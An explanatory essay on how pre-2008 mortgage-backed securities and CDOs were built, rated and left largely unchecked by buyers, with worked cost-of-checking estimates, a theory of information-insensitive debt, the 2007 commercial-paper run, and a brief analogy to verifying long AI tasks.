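# Structured-finance complexity and investors' reliance on credit ratings before 2008, and the comparison with buying long AI tasks

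## What was being sold, and what did an AAA rating promise?

Structured finance means pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool that are paid in a fixed order. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks used it to turn home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit records, into bonds with the highest credit rating, AAA. Banks, insurers and funds around the world bought these bonds, mostly relying on the rating instead of studying the loans. House prices began to fall in 2006, borrowers defaulted in numbers few buyers had planned for, and many of the more complex AAA bonds lost most of their value.

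### From a home loan to a CDO-squared

*Subprime and Synthetic CDOs* (Buckberg, Dunbar and colleagues, 2010) describes how mortgage companies made loans with short-term borrowed money, which they repaid by selling the loans. The purchaser was a trust, a legal shell with no other business, which raised the money by issuing bonds. An investment bank, the underwriter, earned a fee for designing and selling the bonds. A servicer, often the original lender, earned a fee for collecting the monthly payments and passing them to the trust. The seller of the bonds chose a rating agency and paid it to grade them, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and bond buyers got the rating free.

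Such bonds are called residential mortgage-backed securities, or RMBS. Fannie Mae and other housing agencies guarantee RMBS made from loans that meet their standards, but here the term covers only RMBS without that guarantee. Many of these held subprime loans, made to borrowers with damaged or short credit histories or with heavy debts for their income. A common type of subprime loan charged a low fixed rate for two years, after which the monthly payment could jump by 15 to 35 percent or more. Most borrowers therefore planned to refinance, and the loans were very sensitive to house prices.

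Investors in an RMBS hold tranches, which are slices of the pool ranked by who is paid first and who takes losses first. Buckberg and colleagues give the example of a $100 million pool divided, from the top rank to the bottom, into tranches of $80 million, $7.5 million, $2.5 million and $10 million. If borrowers fail to repay $15 million, holders of the two lowest tranches get nothing, holders of the $7.5 million tranche get $5 million back, and holders of the senior tranche lose nothing. That protection is how a pool of risky loans can produce an AAA bond. Investors in the lower tranches earn a higher rate of interest in return for taking losses sooner.

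Underwriters had trouble selling the slices just above the bottom, typically rated BBB. "So we created the investor," the Credit Suisse banker Joe Donovan told a conference, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. The new investor was the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a company that bought slices of many RMBS and paid for them by issuing its own tranches, most of them rated AAA. A large slice called super-senior ranked at the very top, above the ordinary AAA tranche.

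The CDO brought a new round of fees. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010) puts the underwriter's fee at 0.50 to 1.25 percent of the deal. The manager who picked the assets took about 0.35 percent a year if they were mostly BBB slices and about 0.10 percent if they were safer. On a $1 billion CDO of BBB slices, the underwriter would earn $5 million to $12.5 million up front and the manager about $3.5 million a year. At least two agencies usually rated a CDO, and each charged a fee. All these parties earned more when more deals closed, regardless of how the loans later performed.

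CDOs also have middle tranches that are hard to sell, and other CDOs became the main buyers of those. A CDO whose pool consists mainly of tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, found 48 CDO-squareds, worth $31 billion, but 628 of the 727 CDOs in their count held at least some tranches of other CDOs.

Demand for BBB slices outran the supply, and dealers filled the gap with credit default swaps. In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a named security fails. Insurers such as AIG sold this protection to holders of top CDO slices. A synthetic CDO holds swaps on RMBS slices instead of the slices themselves, which may belong to nobody in the deal. The CDO's investors receive the premiums, and their money covers the payouts. Every such deal needs a party on the other side that gains if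 the mortgages go bad, whether it is hedging or betting.

Swaps meant that CDO managers were no longer limited by the supply of actual bonds. According to the Commission's staff, a manager needed about nine months to gather $300 to $400 million of BBB slices without swaps, but could fill a CDO of $1 to $2 billion in three to five weeks with them. Cordell and colleagues traced the 5,496 subprime BBB bonds in their data and found that they appeared 36,901 times in CDOs, in whole, in part or through swaps. As a result, $64 billion of bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets.

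### How a small loss reaches the top

*The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) describes a typical subprime RMBS in which 81 percent of the money is in the AAA slice, 11 percent in AA, 4 percent in A, 3 percent in BBB, and 1 percent in a bottom slice rated BB or unrated. The BBB slice starts to lose money once the pool has lost 1 percent and is wiped out at 4 percent. A $1 billion CDO built only from BBB slices needs the BBB portion of about $33 billion of mortgages.

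If every mortgage pool behind the CDO loses L percent of its value, with L between 1 and 4, each BBB slice loses (L − 1)/3 of its value. Since the CDO owns only these slices, it loses the same fraction of its assets, which is a third at L = 2 and two thirds at L = 3. Applying these losses to the CDO's tranches from the bottom up gives the mortgage loss at which each tranche starts to lose money and the loss at which it has lost everything.

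| CDO tranche | Share of the CDO | Starts to lose at a mortgage loss of | Worthless at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | 4% | 1.00% | 1.12% |
| BBB | 6% | 1.12% | 1.30% |
| A | 6% | 1.30% | 1.48% |
| AA | 8% | 1.48% | 1.72% |
| AAA | 14% | 1.72% | 2.14% |
| Super-senior | 62% | 2.14% | 4.00% |

The AAA slice of the RMBS starts to lose money only when the pool has lost 19 percent. The AAA slice of the CDO is worthless once the pool has lost 2.14 percent, and the super-senior slice above it, also rated AAA, is worthless at 4 percent.

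The example leaves out some protections against losses. Subprime borrowers pay more interest than the bondholders receive, and the surplus absorbs losses before any tranche does. Many trusts also held more in loans than they issued in bonds. Cordell and colleagues measured the protection in actual subprime RMBS and found that, on average, a pool loss of 8 percent wiped out the BBB slices, while the AAA slice was safe up to 23 percent. Forecasts in early 2007 put losses at 3 to 5 percent. By their estimate, losses of 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast would wipe out a CDO of BBB slices, provided the slices failed together. These thresholds are higher than in the table, but the whole CDO still goes from sound to worthless within a narrow range of mortgage losses.

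People thought the super-senior slice was safe because they expected the pools to fail separately. Take a CDO with 100 equal BBB slices, each with a 5 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise sound (thin slices do tend to lose everything or nothing). If they fail independently, about five will fail, give or take two or so. The super-senior slice loses money only if at least 39 fail, which in practice never happens. But if whatever wipes out one slice wipes out all of them, super-senior investors have a 5 percent chance of losing everything. The expected loss on the pool is 5 percent in both cases, and a buyer couldn't tell which case applies by studying a single slice, however carefully.

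*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) makes the same point with two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. A senior claim that fails only if both bonds default has a 1 percent chance of failing if the bonds are independent, and a 10 percent chance if they always default together. A junior claim that fails if either bond defaults has a 19 percent chance of failing if they are independent. Pooling two such junior claims from separate pairs of bonds and dividing the pool again creates a new senior claim with only a 3.6 percent chance of failing. This claim looks safer than the original bonds, although it is made entirely from junior claims. Repackaging can therefore keep producing highly rated securities as long as defaults are independent.

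To see how much an error would matter, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting over five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. In every pool, a junior slice took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle slice took the next 6 percent, and a senior slice took the rest. The 40 middle slices were then pooled into a second security with the same three divisions. They call this second security a CDO-squared, but note that a CDO made of RMBS slices has the same two-layer structure.

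The senior slices of the original pools held up well. When the bonds' chance of default doubled to 10 percent, the slices' expected payoff fell by only 0.01 percent, though they still lost their AAA rating. The second security was far more fragile. Its middle slice started at AAA, fell to the BBB range when the default chance rose from 5 to 7.5 percent, and had lost half its expected payoff at 10 percent. Raising the correlation of defaults within each pool from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the middle slice's expected payoff by a quarter. The top slice kept its AAA rating at a default chance of 10 percent but fell to single B, well below investment grade, at 12.5 percent. The simulation uses round numbers and does not reproduce any actual deal. It also makes the second security look safer than it should, because Coval and colleagues assumed that bonds in different pools default independently of each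 other.

Combining subprime RMBS in a CDO added little diversification. Cordell and colleagues explain that each RMBS already mixed loans from many regions, since the agencies gave better ratings for doing so, and one pool therefore looked much like the next. Lenders had also made the loans at about the same time, and many CDOs held the same bonds. Earlier CDOs had been more varied. Around 2000 their pools included aircraft leases and loans on mobile homes, and mortgage securities made up only about a fifth of issuance. Several of those other assets did badly in the recession that followed, and the industry concluded that managers should stick to housing, which they knew.

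### What the letters meant

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, about whether a borrower or a security will pay what it owes. Coval and colleagues explain that, depending on the agency, it is based on either the probability of default or the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the money that would be lost in a default. They reproduce Fitch figures, drawn from the history of corporate bonds, in which 0.19 percent of AAA bonds defaulted over ten years, compared with 3.74 percent of BBB bonds. All ten grades from AAA down to BBB-minus fall between default rates of 0.02 and 0.75 percent a year, so grading a security correctly takes great precision. The rating of a CDO tranche also depends on how far defaults coincide. Agencies had never needed to estimate this when they rated one company at a time, and they settled on modest figures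 for it.

Agencies stress that their ratings rank securities and do not forecast exact default rates. Even if read as a forecast, an AAA rating leaves out things that matter to an owner, including the economic conditions in which a default would come. Coval and colleagues compare a catastrophe bond, which defaults only after a hurricane or an earthquake, with a contract that defaults only when the stock market has fallen below a set level. The two can have the same chance of default, and so the same rating. A sensible investor would still pay less for the contract, because it defaults when the investor's other assets are also doing badly. Pooling loans makes securities more like the contract, because one borrower's illness or lost job averages out across thousands of loans, but the risk of a general slump remains. An AAA tranche could therefore have the same chance of default as an AAA company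 bond and be worth less.

A rating also doesn't measure what another investor would pay for the security next month, or whether anyone would buy it. One index of BBB subprime RMBS from early 2007 traded as high as 98 cents on the dollar but was at about 5 cents in August 2008. Prices of AAA subprime securities also fell during 2007, well before holders could know whether the securities would miss a payment. Such price drops matter a lot to an investor who borrows against a bond overnight, though they may not matter much to one who plans to hold it for thirty years.

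Sellers wanted tranches rated on the same letter scale as company bonds, partly because many institutions had rules that based what they could buy on ratings. Fitch reported in 2007 that about 60 percent of structured products worldwide carried an AAA rating, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues. By 2006 Moody's, another of the three main agencies, earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured finance and 32 percent from corporate bonds.

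### Growth and collapse, 2004 to 2008

Few people in finance saw this growth as a danger. In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), a speech he gave as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, Haldane recalled the belief that repackaged risk would flow to those best able to bear it. The CDO issuance figures in the table below are estimates by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The turn in house prices and defaults comes from the Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), and the date of the Lehman bankruptcy comes from Haldane.

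| Year | CDOs issued | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $58 billion | Subprime lending climbs steeply and the CDO market takes off |
| 2005 | $106 billion | June: the derivatives trade body publishes a standard swap contract for mortgage securities |
| 2006 | $217 billion | January: trading opens in the ABX, an index of swaps on subprime RMBS. House prices begin to fall |
| 2007 | $162 billion | Mortgage defaults rise sharply. August: credit markets freeze |
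| 2008 | Almost none | 15 September: the investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |

Synthetic deals, together with hybrids that mixed swaps and actual bonds, grew from 17 percent of the market in 2004 to 61 percent in 2007. Cordell and colleagues count $641 billion of these CDOs from 1999 to 2007 and expected investors to lose about 65 percent of that amount. This total is small compared with the $5.8 trillion of mortgages that went into RMBS without a government-backed guarantee over roughly the same years. But Citigroup, Merrill Lynch, AIG and a few others had kept or insured the super-senior slices and set aside little capital against them.

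The comparison with AI arises because a firm that gives an AI system a task that would take a skilled person many hours or days often cannot judge the result without paying for much of that skilled time. Hardie and MacKenzie argue that CDOs paid their buyers too little to cover the cost of analyzing them. A firm that would spend more on checking AI work than it saves by using AI has the same reason to rely on someone else's assurance.

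## What would checking a CDO have cost, and could the return pay for it?

In the 2009 speech, Haldane gave the best-known estimate of the work by counting the pages a careful buyer would have to read. An RMBS prospectus was about 200 pages long. A CDO had a 300-page prospectus and held slices of about 150 RMBS, so its buyer would have to read 30,300 pages. Haldane's figure for a CDO-squared was 1,125,000,300 pages. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted the billion-page figure to reassure readers that nobody really understood these products.

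### Correcting the page count

The billion-page figure is about 300 times too high. Haldane took a CDO-squared with a 300-page prospectus and slices of 125 CDOs in its pool, and calculated

300 + 200 × 150 × 300 × 125 = 1,125,000,300.

The product 200 × 150 is the 30,000 pages of RMBS prospectuses behind one CDO. Haldane then multiplied those pages by the 300 pages of the CDO's own prospectus instead of adding the two, and pages times pages is not a number of pages. Each of the 125 CDOs takes 30,300 pages to read, so the total should be

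300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800.

Even this total counts many documents more than once. The 125 CDOs have 18,750 places for RMBS slices, but Cordell and colleagues found only 5,496 subprime BBB bonds in their data. If the CDO-squared rested entirely on those bonds, its buyer would have at most 5,496 RMBS prospectuses to read, and the total would fall to about 1.1 million pages. Haldane's loan counts, 750,000 for a CDO and 93.75 million for a CDO-squared, have the same problem. The second is more mortgages than existed in the United States. Haldane noted that these counts were maximums and assumed no overlap between pools.

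At two minutes a page, one person needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to read the RMBS prospectus, 1,010 hours for the CDO, and 126,260 hours, or about 63 years of full-time work, for the CDO-squared. Using Haldane's original number, the CDO-squared would have taken almost 19,000 years.

### What the buyer earned

Hardie and MacKenzie examined the money a buyer had to spend on checking. They conducted 104 interviews with traders, modelers, rating agency staff, regulators and others, and studied the offering documents of deals. From these deals they chose one RMBS (Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust 2006-NC2), one CDO (Kleros Real Estate Finance I) and one CDO-squared (Timberwolf I, which Goldman Sachs sold).

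They assumed the buyer borrows $100 million at LIBOR, a benchmark for the rate at which banks lent to each other, and buys the AAA tranche with the highest return. The tranche's interest also rises and falls with LIBOR, so the buyer earns a fixed margin over the cost of borrowing.

| | RMBS | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Yearly return on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
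| Mortgages behind the security | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Return per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

Only the first loan count comes straight from a deal's documents. For the CDO, Hardie and MacKenzie multiplied 88 securities, the largest number its rules implied, by 4,000 loans each, and for the CDO-squared they multiplied 56 CDOs by 350,000 loans each. They did not remove loans that appear more than once, and some of the CDO's holdings were commercial mortgage securities, which contain fewer loans, so the true return per mortgage for both deals was probably higher than the table shows. But they also chose the best-paid AAA tranche in each deal. Three safer tranches of the same RMBS paid margins of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.16 percent, and at 0.04 percent the buyer earns less than $9 a loan.

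Hardie and MacKenzie call this the lemon-squeezing problem. Economists call a good a "lemon" when the seller knows its faults and the buyer doesn't. Here the lemon is the pool of mortgages, and the juice is the interest that homeowners pay. Repackaging the loans doesn't increase those payments, so it can give AAA buyers a higher margin only by building the AAA tranche from riskier claims on them. Each round of repackaging also adds more loans to understand. Hardie and MacKenzie conclude that checking becomes unaffordable even for a buyer who has all the data. They point out that some banks owned mortgage lenders, built CDOs and still lost heavily on the AAA tranches of their own deals.

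Dividing one year's margin by the reading time gives the most that a buyer could pay a reader per hour.

| | Hours of reading | Hourly pay, $100 million purchase | Hourly pay, $10 million purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMBS | 6.7 | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| CDO | 1,010 | $396 | $40 |
| CDO-squared | 126,260 | $10 | $1 |

Paying these rates would use up the whole margin and leave nothing for losses, other costs or profit. Still, $396 an hour could hire a skilled analyst, so a large buyer could have paid someone to read a CDO's documents. A buyer with $10 million to invest would have had a tenth of the money to pay for reading the same documents. Nobody could have paid for a full reading of the CDO-squared.

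The results depend on the size of the pools, and Kleros and Timberwolf held fewer securities than Haldane's typical deals. With 88 RMBS in each CDO and 56 CDOs in the CDO-squared, the rates on a $100 million purchase rise to about $670 an hour for the CDO and $39 an hour for the CDO-squared. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Goldman sold $300 million of Timberwolf to Bear Stearns hedge funds in March 2007 and then marked down its value. At the same 1.30 percent margin, a $300 million purchase would have paid about $117 an hour.

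### Putting the deal through a computer

A buyer who has read the documents knows the rules for dividing the money, but still has to work out what a tranche will pay if, say, a fifth of the borrowers default. Several programs could do this calculation, and Intex was the most widely used. One person whom Hardie and MacKenzie interviewed in January 2009 thought the market could not have existed without it. The bank selling a deal normally wrote the deal's payment rules into an Intex file. A buyer loaded the file and entered assumptions about defaults and other events, and the program calculated the payments to each tranche. Intex doesn't forecast defaults, so the accuracy of its results depends on the buyer's assumptions.

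One bank paid $1.5 million a year for Intex. At the margins above, an investor would need to hold $625 million of RMBS or $375 million of CDO tranches to earn that much. Hardie and MacKenzie think the price was a major reason few investors used the program, especially in Europe.

For an RMBS, the calculation was manageable. One interviewee demonstrated a simple run that took about 20 seconds to set up and 30 seconds to calculate, and said the bank's own servers would need less than ten seconds. A realistic run, with default and interest rates for every month of the security's life, took minutes. But a run covers only one possible future. To estimate a price, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation many times with random values for defaults, early repayments, interest rates and other variables. Interviewees said a rough price needed 100,000 runs and decent measures of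 risk needed a million. At ten seconds a run, 100,000 runs would take one computer about 12 days, or a hundred computers less than three hours.

A CDO took far longer to analyse. The analyst had to choose suitable assumptions for each RMBS in the pool, run Intex on all of them and feed the results into a model of the CDO. An interviewee said that a single scenario took hours, and that an analyst might start it in the evening and look at the result the next morning. If a run takes three hours, 100,000 runs would take one computer 34 years. A large investment bank might have had a thousand computers in 2006. Even if the bank used them for nothing else and divided the work perfectly, the runs would take 12.5 days.

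Hardie and MacKenzie describe a full simulation of a CDO as infeasible, and none of their interviewees reported trying one. Analysts typically ran a base case and a few bad scenarios, perhaps as few as three. Twelve days is too long for a buyer who must decide by the evening, but a bank that plans to hold a large position for years could choose to spend that time.

Even a single run took a very long time for a CDO-squared, and one interviewee refused to work on them for that reason. Some CDOs also held each other's tranches because their managers had agreed to buy from each other, an arrangement people in the market called a circle. Each CDO's payments then depended on the other's, which another interviewee said made valuation completely intractable.

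### Changing pools and short deadlines

Many CDO buyers couldn't have checked all the loans at any price, because the CDO had not yet bought them all. Managers could take up to six months after the sale to finish filling the pool. They could also trade its assets and reinvest the money that came in, within limits set out in the documents. Buyers could study the manager and those limits in advance, but some who bought CDOs in 2005 ended up owning claims on mortgages from 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were much worse.

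CDO managers had little time to check what they bought. They depended on BBB tranches, which were small and hard to find once a deal had sold out, so they had to buy when a new RMBS came to market. Hardie and MacKenzie found that the time for analysis shrank from a week to a day or less as the boom went on. One manager's firm did its Intex work in an hour or two. Banks often sold every tranche of a new RMBS in less than four hours, which is not enough time to read its prospectus at two minutes a page.

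Banks that held CDO tranches for trading faced a different deadline, because they had to value them every day. They also often financed them with overnight loans from lenders who wanted up-to-date values. A week-long analysis was of little use for this, even if the bank could easily afford it. Investors betting against mortgage securities had no such deadline and stood to gain far more than a fraction of a percent.

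### Citigroup's valuation in 2007

Citigroup is the best-documented case of a bank that had to do the full calculation. Norah Barger of the Federal Reserve, in a 2010 interview cited by Hardie and MacKenzie, recalled that Citigroup told regulators in late 2007 that it had left its AAA CDO tranches out when it calculated how much capital its trading business needed. The regulators told it to include them as soon as possible. According to Hardie and MacKenzie, Citigroup had to analyze individual mortgages, which took several months. Barger said Bank of America was in a similar position.

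Until then, Citigroup had valued the tranches without looking at the mortgages. Barnes (2010), who had overseen market risk in the bank's credit trading businesses, explained the method to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Testimony of Murray Barnes*. Staff compared the super-senior tranches with similar AAA tranches that had recently sold, and as a result generally kept them on the books at full value until June 30, 2007. When sales of new CDOs stopped, staff had no recent prices to use. The CDO business then built a model based partly on the cash flows of the underlying RMBS, and refined it over the last quarter of 2007 and the following quarters.

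Two years earlier, the New York Fed's *Product Memo for the Discovery Review of Citigroup's Complex and Illiquid Products* (2005) had called the bank's valuation process well-disciplined. Traders set the values, and independent staff checked them. For one group of products, the traders' values were more cautious than outside prices by a total of $9.9 million. Such checks can catch a trader who inflates a value, but they can't reveal that the whole market is overpricing a security.

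The months of work at Citigroup are weak evidence of what checking one more CDO would have cost once a model existed, because the bank was building its method during a crisis and applying it to a whole portfolio. A bank with holdings that large could also have spread the cost of a model over all of them.

### Did every buyer have to check every loan?

The return per mortgage in Hardie and MacKenzie's table matters only if a buyer has to check every mortgage, and sampling greatly reduces that work. A random sample of 400 loans measures how common a fault is to within about five percentage points, 19 times out of 20, and is almost as precise for a pool of 352,000 loans as for one of 4,507. If the CDO buyer checks only 400 loans, the yearly margin comes to $1,000 per loan checked instead of $1.14. But the buyer would learn little from a single sample about how the pools differ. Taking 400 loans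 from each of the CDO's 88 pools would leave about $11 per loan checked.

Banks checked samples of the loans they bought to turn into RMBS. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010) describes how this worked at Clayton, a loan-review firm where Beal was a senior vice president. Clients usually chose 10 to 20 percent of a pool and paid Clayton a fee for each loan reviewed. Reviewers compared the loan tape, the data file listing the mortgages, with the paperwork, and checked whether each loan met the lender's own guidelines. Clients used the findings to negotiate a lower price or stronger guarantees from the lender. Clayton's reports belonged to those clients, and Beal knew of none that had reached investors. An investor who wanted the same information would have had to pay for a new review.

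The reviews also had limits that a larger sample would not have fixed. Clayton did not check whether the documents in a file were genuine. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sub-prime mortgage watchdogs kept on leash*, a loan checker said a Clayton supervisor threw away documents that seemed fraudulently altered. A Clayton executive said nobody had ever told him about this.

Investors could have afforded even a complete review if they had shared the cost. Beal did not give Clayton's price, but suppose that reviewing a loan cost $200. Reviewing all 4,507 loans in the Citigroup RMBS would then cost about $900,000. For a single investor with $100 million in the deal, that is almost four years of margin. But the deal issued about $768 million of bonds, according to Citigroup Mortgage Loan Trust's *Underwriting Agreement* (2006). If all the bondholders split the cost, each would pay a one-time 0.12 percent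 of their investment, or 0.012 percent for a 10 percent sample.

Reviewing all 352,000 loans behind the CDO at the same price would cost $70 million, which no buyer of a $100 million tranche would pay. But if someone had reviewed each RMBS once, when it was issued, CDO buyers could have used the same reports. The very large numbers for CDOs and CDO-squareds come largely from assuming that each buyer reviews the individual loans from scratch.

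Hardie and MacKenzie explain that investors shared the work in this way before CDOs took over. Specialists bought the middle slices of RMBS, earned a fairly high return for the risk, and had time to go through the electronic loan records. Buyers of the AAA slices relied on the specialists' judgment. CDOs then replaced the specialists by buying the middle slices at lower margins and with less time for analysis.

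Hardie and MacKenzie reply that delegating the analysis works only if the fees cover its cost, and they believe no fee could have done so for CDOs. This is hard to reconcile with the fees in these deals, at least if the task is to read the documents of an ordinary CDO. At $400 an hour, 1,010 hours of reading would cost $404,000. The underwriter of a $1 billion CDO earned at least $5 million, so it could easily have paid for the reading, but it had little reason to.

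Research is also mostly a fixed cost, so a large enough investor can pay for a lot of it even at a low margin. One of Hardie and MacKenzie's examples of low returns is the Dublin unit of the German bank Landesbank Sachsen, which made €44.2 million in 2005 on investments of €8.3 billion, or 0.53 percent. A tenth of that profit would have paid for Intex and a team of analysts. Deutsche Bank earned only €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion to support similar investments, which left much less to spend on research.

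Counting several years of income also makes a check easier to afford. Five years of margin would pay about $1,980 an hour for one reading of the CDO's documents, and about $51 an hour for the CDO-squared's. The true amounts would be lower, because the investment shrinks as borrowers repay their loans, and because a changing pool needs more than one check. But a check that could prevent the loss of most of $100 million might be worth more than several years of margin, depending on how likely it was to uncover a problem.

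The hardest question for the cost argument is whether buyers needed to study individual loans. Hardie and MacKenzie accept that an RMBS buyer didn't need to understand every mortgage and could have learned enough from a clearer picture of subprime lending in a state such as California or Florida. They think a buyer could have got that picture from the loans in a single RMBS, while a CDO held too many loans. But a CDO's pools were very similar, which made its slices likely to fail together. It also meant that a buyer who understood lending in California could have applied that knowledge to most of the pools, which would have made the slices cheaper to study.

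Studying the lenders was another way to cover many pools at once. By 2006, loan buyers were looking closely at how lenders did business as well as sampling their loans, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Due Diligence Still High on the List Of Priorities for MBS Investors* (2006). One lender with problems to find was New Century, whose subsidiary NC Capital is named as the seller in the contract text for the Citigroup RMBS on Law Insider. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, a chapter of its final report, describes how New Century's quality-control staff found severe errors in its lending. The company later closed their department. Its internal auditors also rated the loan production department unsatisfactory in most of their reviews. An outsider might not have been able to see these findings, but anyone who did would have learned something about every pool of New Century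 loans.

Buyers also needed to know how likely the slices were to fail together. The usual shortcut treated each RMBS slice as if it were a company bond with the same rating, and ignored the mortgages behind it. An analyst using this method had to enter a correlation, which is 0 if the slices fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Rating agencies used about 0.3. Many people in the market thought this was far too low, but they didn't know what to use instead.

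A better estimate was possible without a million runs for every CDO. An interviewee told Hardie and MacKenzie that Goldman Sachs combined the shortcut with an analysis of the mortgages themselves. The work needed a large bank of computers in New Jersey, but it was feasible. A small group at one rating agency tried a broadly similar method as an experiment and found correlations of around 0.8. The group was not responsible for rating CDOs, and its result did not affect how the agency rated them.

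## When is it reasonable to buy debt unchecked, and why did buyers stop in 2007?

Bank depositors almost never study their bank's loans, and economists have a theory of why this is usually sensible. Debt is "information-insensitive" if it is so unlikely to lose money that researching it privately costs more than it is worth. Buyers of AAA tranches could sensibly skip the research too, provided the tranches were that safe. The theory also explains how buyers who had never checked could all stop buying within a few weeks.

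### What a check is worth

Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, define the value of information as the overpayment a buyer avoids by learning what a security will pay before deciding whether to buy it. Suppose a bond pays $100, or $60 with probability p, and sells for its expected value of 100 − 40p. An uninformed buyer always buys, and breaks even on average. An informed buyer refuses the bad bonds, and each refusal saves the difference between the price and $60, which is 40 − 40p. Since a bond is bad with probability p, knowing the outcome in advance is worth

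p × (40 − 40p) = 40p(1 − p).

| Chance of a bad outcome (p) | Price | Value of knowing, per bond | Value on bonds with a face value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99.60 | $0.40 | $40,000 |
| 5% | $98.00 | $1.90 | $190,000 |
| 10% | $96.00 | $3.60 | $360,000 |
| 20% | $92.00 | $6.40 | $640,000 |

When p, the chance that a bond is bad, rises from 1 to 5 percent, the bond's price falls by less than 2 percent, but a check becomes almost five times as valuable. If the $404,000 reading of a CDO's documents revealed whether a bond would go bad, it would be worth the cost to a buyer of $10 million of bonds only once p passed 11 percent. For a buyer of $100 million, the threshold would be about 1 percent. Real checks miss some bad bonds, and a check that catches only half of them is worth half as much, so the thresholds for real buyers were higher.

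This formula only helps a buyer who already knows p. A buyer who trusts a rating might believe p is 1 percent when it is really 20 percent. That buyer would pay $99.60 for a bond worth $92 on average, and would think a check on $10 million of bonds was worth $40,000. The check would actually be worth $792,000, because one bond in five would lose $39.60. Whether it is reasonable to skip the check therefore depends on how accurate the buyer's estimate of p is, and most buyers got that estimate from the rating agencies.

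Debt is well suited to being bought unchecked because its payoff is capped. A shareholder profits from learning that a company will do brilliantly, but a bondholder who is owed $100 gets $100 whether the company does brilliantly or just well enough to repay. Dang and colleagues prove that, among securities with the same backing and the same expected payoff, debt gives buyers the least reason to investigate. Loans secured on other debt, such as overnight loans secured on AAA tranches, give lenders even less reason.

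### How bad news stops a sale

One trader's research can hurt everyone else. If some buyers can tell which bonds are bad, they take the good ones at $92 and leave the ones that will pay $60. An uninformed buyer who suspects this will offer little more than $60 for any bond still on sale. Nobody worries about this while p is so low that research costs more than it saves. Once p is high enough to make research worthwhile, buyers have reason to do it and to suspect that others already have.

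As Dang and colleagues recount, Gary Gorton and George Pennacchi argued in 1990 that uninformed people trade in debt to avoid these losses. The debt in their model was riskless, so the model could not produce a crisis. Dang and colleagues allow the debt to be risky and show that a seller facing suspicious buyers may do best to ask for less money. In the bond example, someone who lends $60 gets it back in either case, so they have no reason to investigate.

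In their numerical example, scaled up to dollars, a bank holds debt with a face value of $100 and needs to raise $30 against it. The lender can spend 10 cents to find out what the debt will pay. In normal times the bank raises the $30 easily. After bad news the debt is worth $68 on average, and the bank can raise only $24.40 without giving the lender a reason to investigate. After worse news the debt is worth $40, still more than the bank needs, but the bank can raise only $4 this way, so it is solvent but cannot pay its depositors. A bank desperate for cash can ask for the full $30 and let the lender investigate, but then the deal falls through more than a third of the time.

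### The run of 2007

Subprime securities had no public market price until January 2006, when dealer banks launched the ABX indices. Each index averages the prices of credit default swaps on 20 subprime RMBS tranches with the same original rating, issued in the same half-year. A falling index means that insuring those tranches against losses is getting more expensive. With the ABX, all investors could therefore see the same bad news at the same time.

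Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, track the earliest BBB index. Its spread, roughly the yearly cost of insurance, began 2007 at 1.53 percent and was 5.52 percent on March 1, 6.69 percent at the end of June and 17.38 percent at the end of July. Banks became nervous about lending to each other later. The premium over the expected overnight rate that they charged each other for three-month loans stayed near 0.08 percent for the first half of the year, then jumped to 0.40 percent on August 9 and reached 0.96 percent on September 10.

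The run began in asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt issued by shell companies, called programs, that hold loans and securities. Most new paper came due within four days, and the main buyers were money market funds, which cannot afford even small losses. Programs relied on selling new paper to repay the old. On August 6 the lender American Home Mortgage went bankrupt and delayed repayment of its program's paper. Three days later the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value their subprime securities.

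Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, used records of almost 700,000 sales by about 350 programs to measure what followed. They count a program as being in a run from the week when more than 10 percent of its paper comes due and it sells no new paper, until it sells some again. Before August, fewer than 5 percent of programs were in a run in a typical week. The share rose to more than 30 percent by the end of September and about 40 percent at the end of the year. Hardly any program recovered once a run had begun. The market had been almost $1.2 trillion, and it shrank by $190 billion in August and another $160 billion by the end of the year.

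Investors had little information to tell good programs from bad. Some programs treated their holdings as trade secrets, and in July a Moody's report had described one type, the structured investment vehicle, as an oasis of calm. These vehicles held highly rated securities, about a quarter of them backed by residential mortgages, but no bank had fully promised to support them. The amount of their paper outstanding fell by about 80 percent by December. Investors were much less likely to abandon programs that held a similar share of mortgage securities but had a bank's full backing, apparently because a promise of repayment reassured them more than anything they knew about the assets.

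Covitz and colleagues also tested whether investors picked out the weak programs. In August and September, runs were more common than a program's type, sponsor, rating and terms could explain, but this excess mostly disappeared from October. The early pattern would fit investors who could not tell which programs were sound, but it would also fit investors who understood a program and left because they expected others to leave. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

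A money market fund's commercial paper matured within days, so taking the cash was cheaper than researching the debt. Even Citigroup, with its own staff and data, needed months to value its CDO tranches.

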